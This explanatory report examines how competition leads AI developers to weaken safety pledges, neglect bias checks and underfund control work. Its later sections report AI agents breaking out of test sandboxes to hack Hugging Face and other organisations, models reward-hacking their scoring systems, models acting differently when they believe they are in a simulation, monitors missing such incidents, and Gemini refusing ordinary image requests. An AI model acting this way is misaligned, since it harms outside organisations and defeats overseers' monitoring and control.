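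Anthropic's policy does not promise a delay when a careless rival is close behind or ahead. This closely resembles the 2013 race model, in which a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The policy also depends on Anthropic's belief about its lead, so a mistaken belief could end a delay that the facts would justify. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

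Anthropic's argument against pausing is strongest if a pause would only change who is in front, and weaker if other companies or governments would treat it as a warning and slow down too. Anthropic also has an interest in accepting the argument, because it would lose customers by pausing. Yet a promise it expected to break under pressure would have given the public false confidence, and stating the limits of its commitment openly at least lets others plan for them.

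In return, Anthropic added a duty to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. A later version, from July 2026, still includes the commitments that depend on competitors.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute, says developers now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The written rules are less permissive than that, since both companies must still assess the danger and explain their decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index more cautiously, saying that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a lasting replacement.

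Both companies weakened a written commitment and publicly gave the behaviour of competitors as a reason. These changes allow the companies to relax safeguards, but don't show that they have done so. When Anthropic published version 3.0, it said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved ahead.

### How far leaks and public documents can be trusted

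The evidence about testing times comes largely from unnamed employees and former employees. These sources may know exactly what happened, but people with complaints are more likely to call a journalist than people who thought the tests went well. The companies' replies are usually too general to check. When OpenAI says it struck a good balance, an outsider can't tell how many tests it dropped or what the testers would have done with another month.

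News coverage, like accounts of famous disasters, leaves out uneventful cases. If Google had spent three more months on Bard, there would probably have been no story. Published testing periods may instead overrepresent long tests, because a company that tested for months has more reason to reveal it than one that tested for days. No developer publishes the testing period for every major release along with the date its managers learned of a rival's plans.

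The new clauses could eventually provide a better test. OpenAI's current framework requires it to announce any safeguard it relaxes because of a rival. If Anthropic relies on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, it has to explain in its risk reports how they affected its decision. A disclosure by either company would let outsiders see both the precaution it gave up and the rival it was responding to.

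## Why do bias and fairness checks get neglected?

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic address catastrophic dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that misunderstands some accents or ranks some job applicants unfairly would fall far below that level of harm, so neither framework requires managers to delay its release. Managers can still delay it for other reasons, but when a rival is close, it is easy to put off fixing a fault that breaks no release rule.

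Suppose an employer buys software that wrongly rejects some qualified applicants over 50. The applicants probably never learn why, and the employer notices nothing because it still fills its vacancies. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions, perhaps years after launch. Delaying the launch to look for this fault would have cost the developer money immediately, while most of the benefit would have gone to the applicants, who are not its customers.

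A system can also pass one fairness test and fail another, as in the example of the bank with two groups of loan applicants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were largely correct. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect prediction cannot both give scores the same meaning for each group and make each kind of error at the same rate in each group.

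The choice is even harder for a general-purpose model. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can prescribe what counts as a fair outcome for a system with so many uses. They propose setting out steps for the company that provides the system and for the companies that deploy it. Without agreed steps, a bias test can end in an argument about what counts as a pass, which a team with a launch date will want to avoid.

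### How a good average hides a bad result

A system that is 98% accurate for 90% of its users and 70% accurate for the rest has an overall accuracy of about 95% (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%). If each of a million users makes one request, the larger group gets 18,000 wrong answers and the smaller group gets 30,000. The smaller group is a tenth of the users but gets more than 60% of the errors, and developers can't see this from the overall score.

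To find the gap, the developer has to break down its test results by group. If the test has 500 cases with the same mix as the users, only 50 come from the smaller group. For a measured accuracy p and n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is about ±2 percentage points for the whole test but ±13 points for the smaller group. A gap between 70% and 98% would still be obvious, because even 83%, the top of the smaller group's range, is far below 98%. But if the smaller group's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% after a repair, the developer could not tell whether the repair had worked. The developer could also easily mistake a smaller gap, such as 92% against 98%, for chance.

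Measuring the smaller group's accuracy to within 3 points takes about 900 cases from that group, or some 9,000 in all at the same mix. The developer could use fewer cases by deliberately collecting 900 from the smaller group and about 100 from the larger one, which would measure both to within 3 points. But it would have to know which group each case belonged to. Many companies hold no record of their users' ethnicity or disabilities, and privacy law may limit what they can collect. The developer would also need a separate sample for every other small group it wanted to check.

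Competition for the best overall score makes the problem worse. Raising the larger group's accuracy by one point adds 0.9 points to the overall score, as much as raising the smaller group's accuracy by nine points. So a team that wants to beat a rival's score before launch will usually do better by working on the larger group.

Similar gaps exist in real models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a two-choice test of everyday reasoning in standard Slovenian and the Cerkno dialect. Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 90.0% in the standard language but 53.2% in the dialect, little better than guessing. GPT-5 fell from 99.8% to 88.6%. The more capable model had the smaller gap, so a race to build better models may reduce some biases even if nobody is trying to. Dialect speakers would still get far more wrong answers than other users.

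### Do developers report less on bias than on other risks?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models. It scored their coverage of seven social impacts from 0 to 3: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation.

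The table combines their quarterly scores into yearly averages, counting each model equally. It covers 38 models from 2023, 74 from 2024 and 47 from the first three quarters of 2025.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
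| Financial costs | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Environmental costs | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Reporting on bias fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, then stayed level. The quarterly scores vary a lot, from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third. A changing mix of companies could explain part of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found that the same developers gave less detail over time. Meta reported its bias tests well for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

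Bias still received more coverage in 2025 than costs, privacy or working conditions, and reporting on environmental costs fell further. These scores therefore don't support the claim that bias is the first thing developers neglect. They also measure only what companies publish, and a developer may test for bias thoroughly but keep the results private.

The scores also don't clearly show that competition is the cause. Google averaged 2.0 for bias across all its models in the study, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. Two non-profit developers, Ai2 and EleutherAI, averaged 0.5 and 0.75. If competition were the main reason for saying little about bias, the non-profits should have reported more than the companies, although they may have had too few staff to do so.

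Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate led the company to downplay it. The same person said evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another interviewee said companies concentrate on toxic language because bias is less likely to damage their reputations. Bias is harder to recognise in a screenshot than toxic language, because a biased answer may look normal until someone compares it with many others.

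Outside researchers fill some of the gaps. Their evaluations scored an average of 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. The comparison favours outside researchers, since a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. Their work also often appears after release, when people are already using the model.

Reuel and colleagues did not score tests for catastrophic dangers, so we cannot tell from their data whether bias receives less attention than those dangers. Stanford HAI compared the published results of seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible results on nine tests of general ability, but only 5 of 63 on nine tests of safety and responsibility. Four of the safety and responsibility tests concern security and only one, BBQ, measures bias. BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes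 when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it.

Developers left out standard tests of many risks, including several related to hacking and dangerous knowledge. Stanford HAI notes that developers also run internal tests and attack their own models, but rarely publish the results in a form outsiders can compare.

A survey of businesses by the AI Index team and the consulting firm McKinsey gives stronger evidence of relative neglect. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of businesses actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%, the largest fall for any risk, while the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71% and on cybersecurity from 53% to 61%. Inaccurate answers and security breaches can hurt the business itself, while unfair decisions mostly hurt other people. The survey covers many industries, so it is better evidence about companies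 that use AI than about frontier developers.

### Bias in recent system cards

Anthropic has continued to report on bias. Its 2026 system cards cover "bias and integrity" for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found generally at least as good as its predecessor across several areas of harm. It reported results similar to those of earlier models for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and rated Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. Another card's contents list shows about two pages each on political bias, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity, which together are about as long as the card's section on tests of hacking ability.

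OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points that the company considers most important about the safety of the launch. They include the model's hacking ability, its resistance to jailbreaks and whether monitors can detect its misbehaviour. None concerns bias between groups of people. However, these points are a summary of a much longer card, and OpenAI has studied bias separately by comparing how its models respond to users of different genders and races across 66 kinds of task.

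Political bias has attracted particular attention. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US government agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That November, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described political even-handedness as the "lens" through which the company trains Claude and tests it for bias. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on Anthropic's test, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

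Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI called political bias an open research problem because the industry has no agreed definition of it. OpenAI still measured GPT-5's political objectivity with 500 prompts. The lack of an agreed definition therefore cannot fully explain why developers report so little about other kinds of bias. Developers can choose a definition and run the test when an important customer or a government wants an answer.

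### The teams that did the checking

Companies can also weaken fairness checks by cutting the staff who do them. In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to about seven.

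Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a Microsoft executive, announced that reorganisation. He said the company's leaders were putting very strong pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably would not because the pressures remained the same.

This is unusually direct evidence that haste influenced the first cut. The meeting took place before ChatGPT's release, so Microsoft was apparently trying to get ahead of its competitors rather than reacting to a rival's success. The final dismissals were part of a round of 10,000 job losses, so their cause is less clear. Microsoft also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said in May 2023 that nearly 350 of its staff worked on responsible AI. It had lost people who worked closely with product designers but kept some capacity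 to check for bias.

In Twitter's case, the main cause was instead cost-cutting. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how outside researchers and Twitter's own staff confirmed that the software that cropped pictures for the timeline favoured white faces, after which Twitter stopped using it for most image previews. Twitter was losing money, and in November 2022, soon after buying the company, Elon Musk dismissed about half its staff, including almost all of the internal team responsible for such work.

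Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, saying they would continue to support responsible development. In January 2024, WIRED reported that Google was splitting up the team that had reviewed Bard and hundreds of other projects against its AI principles. Google said the change would strengthen that work. A reviewer who reports to a product manager with a deadline may find it harder to recommend a delay, even if both companies were right that specialists are more useful when they work alongside engineers.

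### Governments that gave fairness less attention

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The government presented the change as part of its plan for economic growth.

The following month, WIRED reported that NIST, the US government's standards agency, had changed its instructions for researchers working with the American AI Safety Institute. The new version no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness. NIST instead asked researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", to promote human flourishing and economic competitiveness. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary,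 said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Britain and the United States had also declined to sign the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to Stanford HAI, Britain objected that the text put too little emphasis on national security, while the American decision reflected a shift towards less regulation and more innovation.

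The European Union's AI Act treats software for hiring, credit and similar decisions as high-risk and requires its developers to examine their data for possible biases, among other duties. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for these uses. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that simpler rules would reduce costs and help European businesses compete. It also proposed letting more companies use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, which could make it easier to test how systems treat different groups.

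In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he was worried about its effect on the technology industry. In August 2025, legislators who could not agree on amendments postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December, President Trump issued an order opposing burdensome state AI laws, arguing that American companies had to be free to innovate to win the AI race. He claimed in the order that Colorado's law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups.

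The order explicitly cited competition as a reason against a fairness rule. The European delay is a weaker example, since companies cannot easily follow unfinished standards. But a delay, whatever its reason, removes one of the few motives that the interviewee from the for-profit developer gave for running an evaluation at all.

### What audits of hiring tools have found

An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to score about 361,000 fictional résumés with randomly varied names and qualifications. On average, the models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. This would be almost impossible to notice in a single application, but it could affect thousands of applicants at a large employer.

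Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) made the task more realistic by adding details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its website, and an instruction to be highly selective. Models that had shown little bias in simpler tests then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this.

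The two studies used different models and instructions, so they do not contradict each other. They show that a developer can get a reassuring result in one setting and a worrying one in another. Neither study measured the decisions of real employers, who may combine a model's score with interviews or other software.

Human review may not correct the bias either. Wilson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

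Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. The city checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, the state comptroller reported in December 2025. Employers therefore ran little risk of being caught if they ignored the law, and paying for an audit gave them no advantage over competitors that skipped it.

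### Grok's posts and Gemini's pictures

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Adolf Hitler. Stanford HAI links the posts to a recent update that relaxed Grok's safety filters. xAI removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. It later blamed outdated instructions, active for about 16 hours, that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and made it more likely to repeat extremist views from users' posts.

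xAI had good reason to be careful with such instructions. In May 2025, Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had promised stricter reviews of changes to its prompts and round-the-clock monitoring. The July failure therefore looks like a safety corner that xAI knew about. The role of competitive pressure is less certain. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the posts, but the company also marketed Grok as less politically correct than its rivals, so it may have relaxed the filters to make its product distinctive and not to save time.

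Google's failure in February 2024 came from an attempt to correct bias. Image generators often draw a doctor as a white man when the request doesn't specify race or sex. Google had adjusted Gemini to show a wider range of people, but the adjustment also affected requests where that range made no sense. Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and sometimes refused to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the feature launched.

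Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, said that the company had not accounted for cases that clearly should not show a range of people, and that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing. Testing a small set of historical requests would probably have revealed the problem. No public evidence shows that Google shortened the tests because of a rival, although Google was competing hard with OpenAI at the time.

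Google could have avoided this failure by testing requests that call for varied pictures, such as "a doctor", as well as requests where the pictures should match history, such as "a German soldier in 1943". Critics of fairness work nonetheless used the pictures as evidence that correcting bias makes AI less accurate. The episode may also have made other developers more reluctant to attempt corrections, since this one caused far more embarrassment than the original stereotypes had.

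### Audits that led to repairs

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that identified a person's sex from a photograph. They named the three companies behind the products: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company that makes Face++. Every product made most of its errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and added two companies (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

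| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies from the first audit released new versions within seven months. The software industry was improving generally, but the much higher error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that the audit helped. The researchers gave each company a figure that customers and journalists could compare with its rivals'. Competition can improve quality when buyers can see it, as with the hospitals in the English reform.

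Public audits may lead companies to fix only what outsiders have measured. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products, which had both been publicly audited by then, had their smallest differences between groups on the task the audits had covered. A company could, for example, reduce its errors in identifying sex but leave similar errors in estimating age. Language models have far more possible uses than face-analysis software, so outsiders would need to test many more tasks to have the same effect.

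### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out fairness?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm existing systems were causing. They and other critics fear that governments and companies will neglect discrimination if they spend their limited time and money on preventing catastrophes.

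Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's priorities in favour of security supports this concern. The same could happen inside a company, because testing for biological weapons risks takes time that testers could use to check for bias. The goals can also conflict technically. Stanford HAI describes recent studies in which training a model to do better on one aspect of responsibility made it worse on others. Improving privacy, for example, could reduce fairness.

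Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is good evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't distract the public, but it may not apply to managers and ministers, who have to divide a fixed budget.

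Research on fairness has also kept growing, though more slowly than research on security and safety. At six major AI conferences, the number of papers on fairness and bias rose from 408 in 2024 to 462 in 2025, while the number on security and safety rose from 521 to 641, according to Stanford HAI.

Safety and fairness sometimes lose support together. The new American instructions of 2025 removed references to both, so interest in one was not the reason for dropping the other. The main reasons developers gave Reuel and colleagues for weak reporting on social impacts were politics, the difficulty of measurement and a lack of business value.

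People on both sides of this dispute also want some of the same precautions. For example, a longer period for outside testing before release would give specialists time to look for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. If a company allows only one week for both, the specialists have to compete for time.

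## Why does work on keeping AI systems under control get neglected?

Loss of control could cause the kind of catastrophe that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI race adds this danger to two that past arms races also carried: war and being overtaken by a rival. The severity of the risk should make control work harder to postpone than a bias check, but managers still have several reasons to delay it when a rival is close.

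Control work includes containment as well as alignment research. Containment limits what a system can reach, often by running it in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the rest of the network. Developers also monitor what their systems do and need a way to stop them. These precautions matter most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

### Rare failures and invisible successes

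A short test will usually miss a failure that happens rarely, however serious it is. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude had got into real computer systems without authorisation, a rate of about one in 23,500. If every run carries the same risk, the chance of seeing at least one such failure in n runs is:

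1 − (1 − 1/23,500)ⁿ

With 1,000 test runs, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is about 4%. A developer would need about 70,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. If it did only 1,000 to save time, it would almost certainly find nothing, and its managers might conclude that the other 69,000 would have been unnecessary. The risk also varies with the task and the set-up, so even 70,000 runs of the wrong kind could miss the failure.

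It is also hard to tell when control work has succeeded. If a company spends a year improving its monitoring and nothing goes wrong, its managers can't tell whether the monitoring prevented an accident or there was none to prevent. But they can easily count the customers they lost to a rival that launched a month earlier.

### Tests that give unclear answers

Researchers at Anthropic acknowledge that some alignment failures may be so rare or so recent that nobody has a test for them. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* have developed a measure of how closely a test resembles real use, to make it harder for models to recognise tests.

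In the incidents that Anthropic found in July, the models mostly made the opposite mistake. They had a real internet connection, but several repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this confusion as the explanation for the incidents. It then reran parts of the tests with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, and its Mythos 5 model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured finishing its task.

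Anthropic also built a simulation of this incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The improvement may be real, but the newer models took such actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time. The result is therefore weak evidence about what they would do outside a simulation.

Monitors can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Another, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies may need to slow down as monitoring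 becomes less reliable.

Managers can easily override unclear test results. They know what a month's delay would cost, but the testers may not be able to say what another month of testing would reveal.

### Safeguards that slow the work down

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the extra computing power its expanded monitoring uses. The company therefore has to pay for it.

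Monitoring also interrupts people's work. Under the rules in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Suppose a company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day, and five of these are dangerous. A monitor that catches all five but also flags 0.5% of the harmless tasks will raise about 250 false alarms. Staff who check 50 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, especially if each pause delays a colleague's experiment.

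Developers train agents on large numbers of automatically scored practice tasks. A model can learn to cheat if a task is faulty, for example by giving a high score when the model hasn't done the work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use for too long. Repairing the damage also takes time. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after finding signs that the model was learning to fool its scoring system.

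### Models that outsiders may never test

Outside evaluators mostly test models that companies plan to release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it.

Companies also use their newest models to build the next ones. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI's report of 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday. An agent's day of work may be worth much less than a researcher's, so this doesn't mean research is going four times as fast. Business Standard reports that, according to OpenAI, agents can complete some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but AI does not yet improve itself without people.

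Suppose a company starts using a model internally in January and lets outsiders test it in March. By then, the model has been helping to build its successor for two months. If the outsiders discover that it sometimes cheats, the company has to recheck two months of code and experiments as well as the model. Waiting for the outsiders' results would avoid this problem, but the company would spend those months working with an older, less useful model while its rivals used their best ones.

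By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its frontier models that involved tools. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, although the outside evaluators who now work inside the company may be able to examine some models before release.

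### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

The team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*. The promised 20% covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so the two percentages may refer to different totals. But even if the total had doubled by the following spring, 20% of the old amount would have been 10% of the new one, still far more than the team reportedly got. OpenAI could argue that it had four years to keep its promise, but it dissolved the team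 after ten months.

Leike resigned in May 2024, hours after Sutskever announced he was leaving. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company said it would spread the team's work across its research groups.

If the figures are right, OpenAI gave control work much less than it had promised. Leike blamed the company's interest in new products. That fits the claim that competition leads companies to neglect this work, but a company without rivals would also want products to sell.

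OpenAI formed another group, the mission alignment team, in about September 2024. By February 2026 it had disbanded this team too and moved its members to other roles, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). The members may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company, so disbanding the team is weaker evidence of neglect than a shortage of computing power would be.

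After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved resources back towards control. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. He gave no figure in those remarks, so outsiders cannot compare the change with the 2023 promise.

### What Anthropic's reassigned staff did

In early April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It then reassigned its product engineers that spring, several months before it found the July incidents. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. The reassignments were temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

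Much of this effort went into keeping attackers out, for example by reducing the number of people and programs with access to Anthropic's models, and only part went into controlling the models themselves. Anthropic also admits that it overlooked its evaluations, particularly those that outside partners ran. Claude got into other organisations' systems during these evaluations.

A company can therefore take many people off new products and still leave a serious gap. A share of computing power, the cost of a monitoring system and a number of engineers also can't be added together, so we can't tell from these figures whether control work is getting more or less priority across the industry.

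### The researchers who left in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Neither company immediately answered AP's request for comment. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

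In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that Benton wants companies to disclose near misses and let independent bodies confirm that they meet minimum standards.

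Coxon and Benton have seen how these companies make decisions. Hubinger's agreement is perhaps stronger evidence, because he still worked at Anthropic and had less reason to embarrass it. But public resignations, like leaks to journalists, overrepresent people with complaints, and Benton was about to join METR, which runs the kind of independent tests he recommends. Their judgements also concern a company's general priorities, so they can't establish why it skipped a particular precaution. We can look more closely at particular cases in the incidents of 2026.

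### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran several of its models with reduced safeguards to test the limits of their hacking ability. Hundreds of agents exchanged messages without permission, and some reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. They broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test.

The agents obtained passwords, some internal data and private code from Hugging Face. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

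OpenAI had several opportunities to step in earlier. In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the headline refers to signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The dates come from a technical report by OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
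| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover the break-in |

According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the problem on 5 July didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, although some of their colleagues had seen them. The company is still reviewing why. Rai reports that in September, outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May.

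The most important missing precaution was monitoring. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents by checking their written reasoning, but it did not run these monitors on the hacking tests. The purpose of the tests explains why OpenAI removed safeguards that would have stopped the models from hacking, but not why it left out monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect the model's score.

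OpenAI says the models behaved this way partly because earlier training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and partly because the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also blames gaps in its monitoring and weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings.

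It does not mention haste or competition. Staff restarted the tests two days after finding a serious intrusion, which may look hasty, but they had fixed the weaknesses they knew about and may have believed the tests were safe. No public evidence shows that a rival's plans or a launch date influenced them.

An independent investigation could have examined this question. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the decisions in May and June, when staff first had a chance to prevent the attack.

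By the test set out at the start, OpenAI left out a precaution it knew about and used elsewhere. Some of its staff also had reason to think the tests needed it. But evidence that competition was the cause is missing.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It found three cases in July and a fourth in August. All four involved hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

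In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and later got into a security company's database. In the other two cases, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside organisations. Anthropic has notified everyone affected.

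The missing precautions were fairly simple. Anthropic had relied largely on the test environment being configured correctly, with no second barrier if it wasn't. It now asks its partners to confirm before every test that the environment is closed, to state which systems the model may attack, and to monitor the test throughout. Previously, it generally checked only a sample of test records after testing.

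The failures therefore went unnoticed for months. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, one incident from April remained undiscovered for about three months, until Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth case, which dated from January.

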